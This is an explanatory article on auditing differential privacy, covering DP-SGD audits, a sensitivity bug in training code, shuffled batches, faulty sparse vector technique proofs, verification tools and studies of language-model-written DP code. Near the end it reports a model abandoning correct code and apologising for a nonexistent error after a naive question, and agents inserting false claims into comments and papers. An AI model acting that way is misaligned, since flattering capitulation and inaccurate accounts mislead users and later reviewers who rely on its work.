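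| Models per dataset | True positives | False positives | Lowest plausible TPR | Highest plausible FPR | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 1 | 21.2% | 5.4% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 29.1% | 1.2% | 3.2 |

The attack is equally good in every row. With 100 models per dataset, the auditor can reject a claim of ε = 1 but not one of ε = 2. Rejecting a claim of ε = 3 takes thousands of models. Most of the difference comes from the FPR, because false positives are rare and their rate is hard to estimate precisely.

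In the MNIST experiment, the attack guessed "present" for 4,922 of the 100,000 models trained with the altered image and for 174 of the 100,000 trained without it. It missed the image in 95% of the models trained with it, but its positive guesses were usually right. If ε were 0.21, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.174% would allow at most about 216 true positives per 100,000. The raw rates give ε ≥ 3.3. With confidence intervals strict enough for an error probability below 10⁻¹⁰, the true positive rate is at least 4.491% and the FPR is at most 0.274%, which gives the published bound of 2.79.

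The attackers tried 25 candidate images with 1,000 models each and used another 2,000 models to pick the loss threshold. Choosing the image and threshold that work best can make a lucky result look like evidence, but they discarded all of these models before the main experiment, so the confidence level holds. They estimate that 1,000 models, about eight hours of work on one graphics processor, would have refuted the claim with 99% confidence.

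### The error in the code

The black-box attack showed that the guarantee was false but not why. Tramèr and colleagues then read the code and found that it divided the sensitivity by the batch size of 4,096.

The program averaged the loss over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's error signal was already 4,096 times smaller when it reached the clipping step. The code clipped this reduced signal to C₂ = 0.01, and with C₁ = 1, one example could still change the batch gradient by up to 0.01. The programmers had assumed that the division came after the clipping, so they set the sensitivity to 0.01/4,096, or about 0.0000024. As a result, the program added noise that was 4,096 times too small.

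The theorem in Stevens and colleagues' paper gives the correct sensitivity, C₁C₂, so the error was in the code. The theorem's upper bound on privacy loss, stated in a related measure, grows with the square of the sensitivity. An error by a factor of 4,096 therefore makes the bound nearly 17 million times as large, which is useless as a guarantee. The true loss is somewhere between the audit's 2.79 and that bound, and may be much higher than 2.79.

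Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. Tramèr and colleagues report that the correct amount of noise made the model significantly less accurate. They also knew of two other DP programs with very similar mistakes.

They also suggest a check that needs no statistics. If each example can contribute at most s to a sum, a batch of 4,096 examples can't produce a gradient longer than 4,096 × s. With the sensitivity in the faulty code, this limit is 0.01, and the program's gradients exceeded it. The record-and-replay tool of Cebere and colleagues is stricter because it measures how much one record changes the sum.

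### Auditing in a single training run

Few organisations can train a large model even twice just to test its privacy. The one-run audit by Steinke and colleagues avoids repeated training by testing many records at once. The auditor prepares records called canaries and flips a fair coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor scores each canary, for example by how much its loss fell during training. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the data and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

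All of these guesses concern the same model, so they are not independent, and the usual statistics for repeated experiments do not apply. Steinke and colleagues proved that the audit is still valid. When δ = 0, the chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads when flipping a coin once per guess, if the coin lands heads with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the limit for a single guess. For ε = 1, an auditor who makes 100 guesses should get at most 73 right on average, and would get 81 or more right less than 5% of the time. A score of 81 therefore refutes ε = 1 with 95% confidence.

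Steinke and colleagues' main experiment used 5,000 canaries among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. At ε = 8, the canaries lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The audit was white-box, meaning the auditor saw every intermediate version of the model, and it used artificial gradients as canaries. For proved ε values of 1, 2 and 8, it gave lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2 and 3.5. Black-box audits, which used real images and only the final model, gave even weaker bounds, and adding ordinary training data weakened them further.

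These bounds are loose mainly because the theorem covers every DP program, including contrived ones that occasionally reveal many canaries at once. Allowing for such programs makes the result very sensitive to δ. In a simulation with ordinary Gaussian noise, the true ε was 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the auditor's 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 proved only that ε was at least 2.68. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that for some algorithms, the bound seems to stay below the true value however many canaries the audit uses.

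*Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) reports that an attack with a stronger way of scoring canaries gives significantly higher lower bounds on CIFAR-10. However, some of the strongest membership inference attacks train many additional models for comparison, so *Detectability without Interference* (2026) rules them out for one-run audits.

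The largest improvement among recent results comes from using more of the information in each score. Earlier one-run audits reduce each score to a guess of "in" or "out", while *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses its numerical value. In a white-box audit of DP-SGD, a canary's score is a sum of noisy measurements over thousands of steps, so the scores approximately follow a Gaussian curve. The auditor fits one curve to the scores of canaries in the data and another to the scores of those left out, allows for errors in the fit, and calculates ε from the two curves.

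They compared this method with the 2023 audit and with a 2025 method by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. The test programs all had a stated ε of 8, and three contained deliberate errors.

| Program | True ε | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the clipping limit | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
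| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Sampling rate twice the recorded rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

An audit detects an error only if its bound exceeds 8. The 2023 method missed all three errors, including one that nearly tripled the privacy loss. The 2025 method caught two, and the new one caught all three. The new method also got tighter bounds from 100 canaries than the older ones did from nearly 2,500.

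The new method gets this extra power by assuming that the scores follow Gaussian curves, and its 95% confidence level holds only if they do. Agrawal and colleagues found a close fit in their experiments, and their three errors do not change the shape of the curves. An error that did could make the result unreliable. The older audit is looser but valid for any program.

### Shuffled batches and the wrong theorem

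A more widespread problem is that many DP-SGD programs don't form batches the way their privacy accounting assumes. The usual privacy accountant assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record enters each batch independently with a fixed probability, so batch sizes vary and a record may appear several times during one pass through the data or not at all. Most programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into batches of equal size, so every record appears exactly once per pass. Shuffling is faster because it avoids fetching random records from a large dataset and because graphics processors work best with fixed-size batches.

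The 2016 paper already noted that batches in practice came from shuffling, but it assumed independent sampling to make the analysis easier. The theorem is correct, but others then reported the same figures for programs that shuffle, which do not meet its conditions.

*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares the privacy of Poisson sampling and shuffling for one pass of 10,000 steps with δ = 10⁻⁶. With σ = 0.5, Poisson sampling gives ε below 1.96, but shuffling gives ε above 10.99. Going through the data in a fixed order gives almost the same ε as shuffling, so in this case shuffling adds practically no privacy. With σ = 1.3, the figures are 0.031 for Poisson sampling and 0.26 for shuffling.

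Shuffling leaks more because the batches have a fixed size. Suppose an attacker knows that every record except the target contributes −1 to its batch. In a shuffled batch of 100, the total before noise is exactly −100 unless the target is there, so the other batches help the attacker locate it. With Poisson sampling, the target's presence in one batch gives no information about whether it is in the others. However, Chua and colleagues proved that, for large enough values of ε, shuffling needs a smaller δ than Poisson sampling does.

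*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) checked 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. It audited a simplified version of DP-SGD with ten million simulated outputs per setting. In two thirds of the settings, the measured privacy loss was substantially above the figure for Poisson sampling. The largest gap was for a language model with a stated ε of 3.00 and a measured lower bound of 12.73. For an image classifier, the figures were 7.53 and 13.54.

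These audits assume an attacker who controls every gradient and sees every noisy step. The DP guarantee covers such an attacker, so the results refute the stated values for shuffled training. They do not show that someone with only the finished model could learn as much. Some of the gaps are also too small to be convincing, such as in one CIFAR-10 setting where the stated value was 6.24 and the measured value was 6.39. Annamalai and colleagues reported the result for the best threshold without testing it on new data, which lowers the real confidence below 95%.

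A privacy guarantee calculated for Poisson sampling is always unearned if the code shuffles its data instead, because the theorem behind it covers a different algorithm. Whether the guarantee is also false depends on the settings. Developers can avoid the problem by implementing Poisson sampling, which Opacus offers, or by using a proof that fits their batches. Stevens and colleagues took the second approach, with a theorem that assumes separate batches and claims no benefit from random sampling.

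Programs can also shuffle incorrectly. Some shuffle only within a small buffer, and others form the batches before shuffling their order. Annamalai and colleagues found the second pattern in about 290 public code files, compared with 10,800 that shuffled first. Those files are for ordinary training, but private training often reuses such code. For a stated ε of 0.1, the second pattern produced a measured privacy loss of 1.0.

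*Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) reports that deployed programs still shuffle, so the mismatch persists. It gives tight bounds for random allocation, a similar scheme that is easier to analyse, but its method does not work for shuffling.

### Why a failed attack is not evidence of privacy

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked shuffled training with attackers of different strengths. One set of experiments used a small image classifier with a batch size of 100 and a stated ε of 1. An attacker who could insert one artificial gradient into each batch obtained a lower bound on ε of about 3.5. A weaker attacker, who controlled only the target record's gradient, did not obtain a bound above the stated ε in any setting. An auditor who tried only the weaker attack would have missed that the guarantee was false.

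Whether a test refutes a guarantee depends on the number of trained models as well as the attack. In another experiment with a stated ε of 1, outputs from 1,000 models did not refute the guarantee, but outputs from 10,000 did. In some of the simulated settings with little noise, even a billion outputs were too few for the estimate to settle.

Refuting a claimed ε by repeated training takes many more models when ε is large. Even an attack that makes no mistakes on 1,000 models per dataset proves only that ε is at least 5.6, at 95% confidence. Refuting a claim of ε = 8 would take about 11,000 models per dataset, even with such an attack. One-run audits avoid most of this training, but the auditor has to insert the canaries before training, so the procedure can't be used on a model already trained without them.

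Even a good audit can miss small violations. According to Modi and colleagues, the best audits of DP-SGD now come within about 30% of the proved bound under many assumptions about the attacker. A coding error that raised the privacy loss by 10% would usually fall within that gap. The violation in the MNIST case was much easier to detect, because the program added thousands of times too little noise and the claimed ε was very low.

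An audit also tests only the records inserted for it, so a failed attack with the altered digit would not have confirmed the guarantee, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. If a program leaks only when a record contains a rare diagnosis or an extreme value, inserting records without that feature will not expose the leak. Likewise, a coding agent that attacks its own private training code and finds no leak has not confirmed that the code is private.

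## Published privacy proofs that were wrong: the sparse vector technique

Stevens and colleagues had a correct theorem but faulty code. In other cases the published proof is wrong, and a well-known example is the sparse vector technique (SVT), a method for answering a long series of yes-or-no questions about private data. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared six versions of it, including their own. Four did not provide the privacy that their authors had claimed to prove.

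### How the technique works

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 1,000 diseases affect more than 100 of its patients, and a patient can have any number of them. If it publishes a noisy count for every disease with a total privacy budget of ε = 1, simple composition gives each count ε = 0.001, so the noise has scale 1,000. The sparse vector technique (SVT) publishes only whether each count is above or below the threshold, and only the "above" answers use up more of the privacy budget.

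For queries of sensitivity 1, the version by Lyu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold. Keep the result secret and use it for every query.
2. For each query, add fresh Laplace noise of scale 4c/ε to the true answer, where c is the number of "above" answers allowed.
3. Publish "above" if the noisy answer reaches the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise.
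4. Stop after c "above" answers.

With ε = 1 and c = 10, the query noise has scale 40 regardless of the number of queries. The analyst can also choose each query after seeing the earlier answers.

The proof compares a dataset x with a neighbour x′. Suppose that every answer on x is "below". A query's true answer can be at most 1 higher on x′, so if the noisy threshold is also 1 higher there, each query is at least as likely to fall below it as on x. Noise of scale 2/ε makes any threshold value at most e^(ε/2) times as likely as the value 1 higher. The total privacy loss from a series of "below" answers is therefore at most ε/2, however long the series is.

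An "above" answer does add to the privacy loss. The threshold on x′ is 1 higher and the true answer may be 1 lower, so the query noise has to make up a difference of 2. With scale 4c/ε, this changes the probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/(2c)). There are at most c such answers, so together they add another ε/2, which brings the total to ε.

### Four faulty versions

The table gives the noise scales for queries of sensitivity 1.

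| Version | Threshold noise | Query noise | Stops after c "above" answers | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | 2/ε | 4c/ε | Yes | ε |
| Dwork and Roth's textbook, 2014 | 2c/ε, redrawn after each "above" | 4c/ε | Yes | ε |
| Roth's lecture notes, 2011 | 2/ε | 2c/ε | Yes | No finite bound |
| Lee and Clifton, 2014 | 4/ε | 4/(3ε) | Yes | Up to (1 + 6c)ε/4 |
| Stoddard and colleagues, 2014 | 2/ε | None | No | No finite bound |
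| Chen and colleagues, 2015 | 2/ε | 2/ε | No | No finite bound |

The version in the lecture notes, which *PrivTree* (2016) calls the "vanilla" technique, publishes the noisy answer instead of the word "above". Anyone who sees 103.2 knows that the noisy threshold is at most 103.2. The argument that "below" answers add no privacy loss depends on the threshold staying secret, so it no longer applies. One step of the proof wrongly drops the condition that a published answer must exceed the noisy threshold. The query noise is also too small, but that alone would only have raised the loss to 1.5ε.

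The other three faulty proofs share a different mistake. A series of only "above" answers also has a small bound, obtained by lowering the threshold by 1 instead of raising it. The proofs raise the threshold to bound the "below" answers, lower it to bound the "above" answers, and multiply the two bounds. This is invalid because all the answers depend on the same noisy threshold, which cannot be raised and lowered at the same time.

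In symbols, let p(z) be the density of the threshold noise. Let f(z) be the probability that the "below" answers come out as they did when the noise is z, and let g(z) be the same probability for the "above" answers. The faulty proofs rely on

∫ p(z) f(z) g(z) dz = ∫ p(z) f(z) dz · ∫ p(z) g(z) dz,

which is false in general.

The mistake makes safeguards look unnecessary because neither of the two separate bounds needs a limit on the number of answers or noise on the queries. Chen and colleagues removed the stop, and Stoddard and colleagues removed both the stop and the query noise. Lee and Clifton kept the stop but did not increase the query noise with c. They used their version to find frequent combinations of items, with c between 50 and 400. For counts of item combinations, Lyu and colleagues give a smaller bound of (1 + 3c)ε/4, so a stated ε of 0.1 becomes a bound of 3.8 for c = 50 and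 30 for c = 400.

Lyu and colleagues consider the error in the lecture notes repairable, because the main theoretical results still hold with a corrected version. The errors in the three later papers are more serious, because those papers claimed a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy, and the correct noise makes their methods significantly less accurate. All three used SVT on queries known in advance. For such queries, Lyu and colleagues found that repeated use of the exponential mechanism is more accurate.

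Some papers also used SVT to check whether an estimate was close to the true answer. They compared |estimate − true answer + noise| with the noisy threshold. An absolute value is never negative, so a "below" answer reveals that the noisy threshold is positive. Adding the noise after taking the absolute value fixes the problem. Lyu and colleagues attribute this leak to "above" answers, apparently by mistake.

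### A counterexample

Lyu and colleagues refuted the version by Stoddard and colleagues using only two queries and a threshold of 0. The true answers are 0 and 1 on dataset x, and 1 and 0 on its neighbour x′. This can happen if each query counts patients with a different disease and one patient's record is replaced.

Consider the output "below, above". This version adds no noise to the answers, so only the threshold noise z matters.

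- On x, the output requires 0 < z and 1 ≥ z. Any z between 0 and 1 will do, and for ε = 1 this has a probability of 19.7%.
- On x′, it requires 1 < z and 0 ≥ z, which is impossible.

The output therefore occurs in about a fifth of the runs on x and never on x′, so this version is not differentially private for any finite ε when δ = 0. The same is true if neighbours differ by one added record, because true answers of 0 and 1 can produce "below, above" but true answers of 0 and 0 cannot.

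In the correct version with ε = 1 and c = 1, the same output has probability 25% on x and 17% on x′. The ratio is 1.5, below the permitted maximum of 2.72.

A black-box tester can find a difference as large as the one in the faulty version. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (2018) describes StatDP, a statistical tester that its developers ran on a correct SVT and on the main faulty versions. StatDP found no violation in the correct one.

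Refutations by hand can also be wrong. The first paper to report errors in these SVT versions included a proof that a generalised form of them had no finite privacy loss. Lyu and colleagues realised the proof was invalid when they noticed that it would also "refute" their own version, which they had proved private. The conclusion was still right for the version by Chen and colleagues, for which Lyu and colleagues cite a separate proof.

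### Machine-checked proofs about pairs of runs

Errors like these are a good reason to have a computer check the proof. For differential privacy (DP), the usual approach is a relational proof, which analyses two runs of the program side by side, on neighbouring datasets.

*Verifying Differential Privacy in TLA+ via Self-Products* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrates a simple form of this, based on a 2014 construction by Barthe and colleagues. A script merges the two runs into one program with two copies of every variable. Wherever the original adds Laplace noise to a value, both copies receive the same arbitrary result, and a counter increases by ε times the difference between the two values. Both copies must take the same branch every time. If the outputs always agree and the counter never exceeds the stated loss, the original program is private. The record-and-replay tool of Cebere and colleagues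 also copies noisy outputs from one run to the other, but it tests particular datasets rather than proving the result for all of them.

This method cannot prove SVT private because the counter would increase for every query whose true answer differs, including those that come out "below". Proving SVT private requires a more flexible coupling (a way of pairing the random draws in one run with those in the other).

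In *Modular Verification of Differential Privacy in Probabilistic Higher-Order Separation Logic*, Haselwarter, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) use such a coupling in a library of DP algorithms. They checked the library's proofs in Rocq, a program that verifies proofs people write in it. Their logic, Clutch-DP, treats the privacy budget as credits that a proof can use up.

For SVT with c = 1, the proof starts with ε credits. It uses half of them to pair the draws so that the noisy threshold is exactly 1 higher in the second run. For each query, it then uses the other half to pair the noisy answers so that both runs give the same result. If the result is "above", those credits are used up and the search ends. If it is "below", the proof recovers them for the next query. Haselwarter and colleagues had to prove a new theorem about couplings to justify this recovery, which formalizes the fact that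 "below" answers don't use up any of the privacy budget.

The library's full SVT is online, so a user can choose each query after seeing the previous answers. After every "above" answer, it restarts the single search with a new noisy threshold, as Dwork and Roth's textbook version does. If each search uses ε of the privacy budget, finding N queries above the threshold uses Nε. The proof of the full SVT relies only on the single search's specification, so a programmer could replace the single search with another that meets the same specification.

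However, the SVT function keeps answering queries after N "above" answers, and the specification does not cover those later calls. The library also contains a program that calls the function and stops in time, and the proof covers that whole program. Someone who calls the function from unverified code has to enforce the limit themselves, a safeguard that two of the faulty published versions lack.

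### Automatic proof and refutation

The proofs in TLA+ and Rocq need a person to supply the main ideas. Bhusal, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Algorithms for Verifying Differential Privacy with Gaussian Distributions*, present a tool, DiPApprox, that needs no such help but handles only small programs. It computes the probability of every output o on each pair of neighbouring inputs and checks whether

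Σ max(Pr[M(x) = o] − e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = o], 0) ≤ δ,

where the sum runs over all outputs. This is equivalent to the definition of DP but avoids a separate check for every set of outputs. SVT with 25 queries and c = 1 has 26 possible outputs, and these form about 67 million sets.

These probabilities have no simple formula under Gaussian noise, so DiPApprox computes a lower and an upper bound for each. If the upper bound on the sum is at most δ, the program is private. If the lower bound exceeds δ, the program is not private, and DiPApprox reports a counterexample. Otherwise, it increases the precision and returns "Unknown" if the bounds are still inconclusive.

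For an SVT with Gaussian noise, DiPApprox verified a privacy loss of ε = 1.24 and δ = 0.01 for up to five queries, with true answers limited to 0 and 1. The five-query case took 77 seconds. With 25 queries, it checked a single pair of inputs in about seven minutes but ran out of memory on the full set of pairs. The written theorem for this algorithm covers up to 99 queries at the same ε and δ, so the automatic result is much narrower. Refuting insecure versions took one or two seconds.

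*SuperDP* (Chatterjee, Goharshady and Žikelić, 2026) covers only refutation, and only for δ = 0. Its tool searches for two neighbouring inputs and a non-negative function f of the output whose expected value is more than e^ε times as large on one input as on the other. Such a function exists exactly when the program violates ε-DP.

For example, in randomised response, a survey method, a student asked about cheating answers truthfully with probability ½ and otherwise says "yes" or "no" at random. A student who has cheated says "yes" 75% of the time, and one who has not says it 25% of the time. If f is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", its expected values for the two students differ by a factor of 3, which refutes any claimed ε below ln 3 ≈ 1.1. For more complicated programs, SuperDP looks for polynomials that bound the expected value from below on one input and from above on the other. Because these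 bounds are proved, a refutation does not depend on random sampling.

SuperDP gave the best results on 13 of 15 test programs but failed on the other two, one of which was SVT. The task was to show that a correct SVT with ε = 1 does not satisfy some smaller ε. SuperDP ran out of time after five minutes because polynomials poorly describe the probability that a noisy value exceeds a threshold. StatDP and an older tool, CheckDP, both showed in about a minute that the program does not satisfy ε = 0.9.

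Those two tools also returned false refutations elsewhere. CheckDP wrongly refuted ε = 15 for randomised response, which Chatterjee and colleagues attribute to a bug in the code that validates counterexamples. StatDP wrongly refuted ε = 1.3 for a program whose true privacy loss is 0.69. Chatterjee and colleagues counted any p-value below 0.1 as a refutation, a lenient threshold that makes false alarms more likely.

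| Tool | Input | Result | Programs | Arithmetic and randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz's TLA+ method | Algorithm in PlusCal, definition of neighbours, invariant | Checked proof, or a test of small cases | Programs with loops and Laplace noise | Takes some facts about real numbers on trust; ideal noise |
| Clutch-DP | Program in an ML-like language, human-written proof | Checked proof of (ε, δ)-DP | Programs with loops, stored state and functions as values | Exact integers; ideal Laplace noise on whole numbers |
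| DiPApprox | Program, definition of neighbours, fixed ε, δ and noise level | "DP", "Not DP" or "Unknown" | Programs without open-ended loops, with finitely many inputs and outputs | Real numbers with error limits; ideal Gaussian or Laplace noise |
| SuperDP | Program, definition of neighbours, ε | Refutation or "Unknown" | Programs with polynomial arithmetic, including loops | Real numbers; ideal noise from standard distributions |

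All four assume ideal noise, so they would miss the floating-point leaks that Mironov exploited, as well as predictable random numbers.

### Python written by a coding agent

None of these four tools accepts ordinary Python. If a coding agent writes an SVT program that reads a patient table, counts diagnoses and draws noise from NumPy, someone must rewrite the algorithm in a tool's language before using that tool. The rewritten version replaces NumPy's generator with ideal noise and the table operations with queries of sensitivity 1. For DiPApprox, that version must also fix the number of queries and limit the possible answers.

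Each replacement leaves something unchecked. If the Python code counts hospital visits instead of patients, one person can change a count by more than 1, so a proof that assumes a sensitivity of 1 does not apply. The Python code may also reveal more than its model does. For example, a debugging log that records the noisy threshold would cause the same leak as the version in the lecture notes, but the log would probably not appear in the translation.

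A careful translation can still change the program. Haselwarter and colleagues show the search for a single "above" answer in both Python and their own language. The Python class has a flag that blocks further queries after the first "above". The verified function has no such flag, and under its specification the caller is responsible for stopping. Both are private if the caller follows the rules, but the proof covers only the verified function. They think their language can represent the important features of such Python code, but no theorem connects the Python class to the verified function.

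The risk is greater if the same agent writes the program and the translation. Suppose its Python code omits the factor c from the query noise, as Lee and Clifton did, but the agent translates the textbook algorithm it meant to write. The Python program's guarantee would then be false even though the proof of the translation is valid. Black-box tests and record-and-replay avoid this problem because they run the Python code itself.

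The tests of these tools used algorithms from the privacy literature and small examples, not AI-written code, so they don't measure how often an agent's translation would match its program.

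## Differential privacy code written with language models

Students now often ask a language model to write their differential privacy (DP) programs, a habit Chu, Tian and colleagues noticed in their own DP course (*DPCheatSheet*, 2025). They watched nine people do this with ChatGPT. Six were novices, data science or computer science students who couldn't name any DP technique. The other three were a professor and two doctoral students with at least two years of DP research.

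### What novices and experts got from ChatGPT

Each participant received a made-up log of software events that recorded the user and one of seven product types for each event. Participants had to find the products with above-average error rates while protecting the users with DP. Chu and colleagues counted a program as correct if it ran, did the right calculation and met the guarantee the participant stated. All three experts succeeded, even when ChatGPT's first code was invalid, and all six novices failed.

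Most novices never decided on a privacy budget or a privacy unit (whether the guarantee protects a single event or everything one user did). One asked ChatGPT to "propose a solution using differential privacy". Given such requests, ChatGPT set the budget arbitrarily and mixed up the units, for example by stating a guarantee for users but computing the sensitivity for events. If one user caused 40 errors, the error count has a sensitivity of 1 for events but at least 40 for users. An expert who saw this mismatch told ChatGPT that its code suited event-level DP and asked for user-level DP instead.

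The novices also had trouble checking the code. One saw that the noisy results were close to the true ones and wondered whether they protected anyone's privacy. The worry was reasonable, but a correct program's results can be just as close if there are enough users. Another novice received code that added noise to the counts, and two exchanges later the model's code added noise to the error rates, with no explanation. The experts asked fewer questions and told the model to fix one error at a time.

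Chu and colleagues also worked out the decisions behind a correct program. The program adds noise to two counts for each of seven products, all events and error events, so 14 counts share the budget of ε = 1. A user can cause any number of events, so the program keeps at most five per user. Each count has a sensitivity of 5 and a budget of 1/14, which gives noise of scale 70. This scale is right if the limit of five applies to each product separately. If the limit applies to all of a user's events together, the user can change the 14 counts by at most 10 in total, so noise of scale 10 is enough. One expert asked ChatGPT to compare essentially these two limits.

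### Five mistakes in fifteen programs

Prompts more precise than the novices' also produced faulty code. Chu and colleagues gave GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, prompts that specified the privacy unit, the definition of neighbours and a total budget of ε = 1. It wrote five programs for each of three tasks: an average, the error-rate comparison and an analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same mean. Two of the researchers read the code line by line and found that none of the 15 programs satisfied DP. Some contained two of the mistakes in the table.

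| Mistake | Example | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sensitivity | Assumes that one user changes an average by at most 1, when the change can reach 7 | 5 |
| Setting taken from the data | Divides 7 by the exact number of users to get the sensitivity | 3 |
| Partial protection | Divides a noisy sum by an exact count | 3 |
| Excess noise | Adds noise to an average instead of to the sum and the count | 2 |
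| Exceeded budget | Spends ε = 1 on each of seven products | 8 |

The most common mistake was exceeding the budget. The same user can appear under all seven products, so the total privacy loss in the table's example is 7. An outcome can then be almost 1,100 times as likely with a user's data as without it, instead of 2.72 times.

Excess noise makes a program less useful but not less private. The average here was the number of product types per user, which lies between 1 and 7. Noise large enough to cover the worst case, a dataset with hardly any users, would obscure it. If the program instead adds noise to the sum and the count separately, using half the privacy budget for each, the noise scales are 14 for the sum and 2 for the count. With 1,000 users, this usually changes the average by only a few hundredths.

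The researchers then sent GPT-4o a list of the five mistakes, with faulty and corrected code for each, and asked it to check its own programs. It repaired all five programs that computed averages but none of the other ten. It left the original mistakes in eight of those and replaced one mistake with another in the other two.

GPT-4o is more than two years old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The tasks also involved small programs written in a chat window, while coding agents now handle large projects.

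### Teaching people to find the mistakes

Chu and colleagues first built an interface with a checklist of the five mistakes, but replaced it with a short course, DPCheatSheet, because the novices who tried the checklist didn't know enough to answer its questions. In a video, an expert corrects a model's program step by step. Learners then look at five programs, each with one mistake, and choose the right diagnosis from three options.

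In a test with 24 students, half took the DPCheatSheet course and half got a conventional video, a handout and a quiz. Both groups then looked for mistakes in two programs that ChatGPT had written, without help from a model. The DPCheatSheet group found 66.7% of the listed mistakes, and the other group found 15.0%.

The comparison favours DPCheatSheet because its group had just practised on the five types of mistake in the test and had trained for about twice as long, 24 minutes instead of 12. The result shows that people can quickly learn to recognise known mistakes, but not that they would notice a new one.

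Even after this training, only three of the 12 students noticed the exceeded budget, the mistake GPT-4o had made most often. Eleven noticed the exact count. Several said they had treated the seven products as separate data, which would mean the privacy losses did not need to be added together. That would be correct only if no one used more than one product.

The two test programs also have faults that the answer key leaves out. One program prints a line for every product that occurs in the data, so if only one person used product F, that line reveals the person's presence. The list of classes in diffprivlib's logistic regression leaks in the same way. The other program's final table includes the exact error rates beside the noisy ones, so publishing the table would reveal the true values. If the researchers overlooked these faults, they may also have missed some in their review of the 15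 GPT-4o programs.

The first test program prints "with epsilon = 1.0" above its results, so someone who sees only the output gets a false privacy guarantee.

At least three days later, five students from the DPCheatSheet group came back to write a DP program with ChatGPT. Each chose a question about a dataset on students' social media use. Two of the five programs were valid. The students fixed eight of the 11 mistakes, and two of the remaining three were cases of exceeding the privacy budget.

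### A specialist's account of client code

Professional projects show some of the same problems. In *Observations on LLMs for privacy work*, DP consultant Damien Desfontaines describes software that clients built with language models and then hired him to review. He also co-authored the library audit by Cebere and colleagues.

He had expected terrible designs and was mostly "pleasantly surprised". The models gave roughly correct advice about DP and proposed sensible features. Every design had gaps the client could not have detected, some potentially severe, but he could always fix them without starting over. Clients can now try out DP before they pay a specialist. A few years ago, they needed weeks or months of a specialist's time to learn whether it would work for them.

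The code was worse, and Desfontaines calls it "always flawed", with both basic mistakes and subtle bugs. In one case, though, a model first wrote correct code. When he asked a naive question about it, the model apologised for a supposed error and replaced the code with an incorrect version. A novice who asks questions to understand a correct program could therefore end up with a broken one.

He also found false statements in code comments, which the next coding agent to read the file took as fact. Young and Bjørner (2026), in *Theory Under Construction*, describe the same process in research software that agents wrote over many sessions. A model adds an invented number to a draft paper, then treats it as established in later steps because it can't tell its own earlier output from verified facts. Their system, Comet-H, prompts a model to check the claims against evidence whenever a project's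 paper or README file changes, but a false comment in the source code would not trigger this check.

Code comments can also leak data. Desfontaines shows a session in which he asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to stop putting accuracy figures computed from the raw data in its comments. Anyone who can read the source code can read those figures, even if the program's output is private.

Desfontaines says that his evidence is anecdotal, not "hard data", and that it has a "huge selection bias" because he hears only from people who contact him. They may be more careful than average, in which case typical projects are worse than the ones he sees. They may also come to him because their projects are unusually difficult. He also has a commercial interest, since he sells reviews and ends the post by recommending that people consult an expert before deployment.

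### Why running the code rarely reveals a privacy fault

Desfontaines offers three explanations for the gap between design and code, without much confidence in any of them. The first is that models may lack the real understanding that rigour requires. The second is that small flaws in a design are easy to correct early and often do little harm, while flaws in a large program are hard to find. The third is that coding agents check their work mainly by running it.

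An agent that has changed a script may rerun it in ten configurations to check that every output is bit-for-bit identical to what it was before. This test catches many ordinary bugs, but a script that leaked private data before the change will leak the same data afterwards and still pass.

He adds that privacy faults typically can't be detected empirically. This is true of the tests agents usually run, but it is too strong as a general claim, because the audit of the MNIST training code and the record-and-replay tool of Cebere and colleagues both found faults by comparing runs on neighbouring datasets.

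Ordinary testing can even lead a programmer to introduce a fault, because a program with too little noise gives more accurate and stable results. One of the five returning students in the DPCheatSheet research wrote a private linear regression whose results varied too much between runs. The student found by trial and error that adding the noise elsewhere made the results more stable, but the new version used the full privacy budget twice.

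GPT-4o also failed when the researchers asked it to inspect its programs against a list of mistakes, so the habit of running code can't be the whole explanation.

### Libraries that are hard to misuse

Desfontaines wants models to build on DP libraries instead of writing the DP parts themselves. He asks for interfaces that are hard to misuse and that make the assumptions and guarantees easy to understand, which would also make the finished code easier to review. The libraries also need enough features and speed, because models often work around a library's limits by rewriting everything from scratch.

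Cebere and colleagues likewise recommend OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, which build programs from vetted operations and track the sensitivity. Desfontaines helped develop Tumult Analytics, so this advice is not entirely independent. The audit found no violations in the two OpenDP algorithms it tested and did not cover Tumult Analytics.

Such libraries could prevent several of the mistakes in GPT-4o's programs. Tumult Analytics and Google's accounting library both require the programmer to choose a definition of neighbours, a decision that novices tended to leave to ChatGPT. A library that tracks the total privacy budget can block further queries once it is used up. But if the program can also read the raw data directly, the library can't stop it from dividing by an exact count or printing a column of exact error rates.

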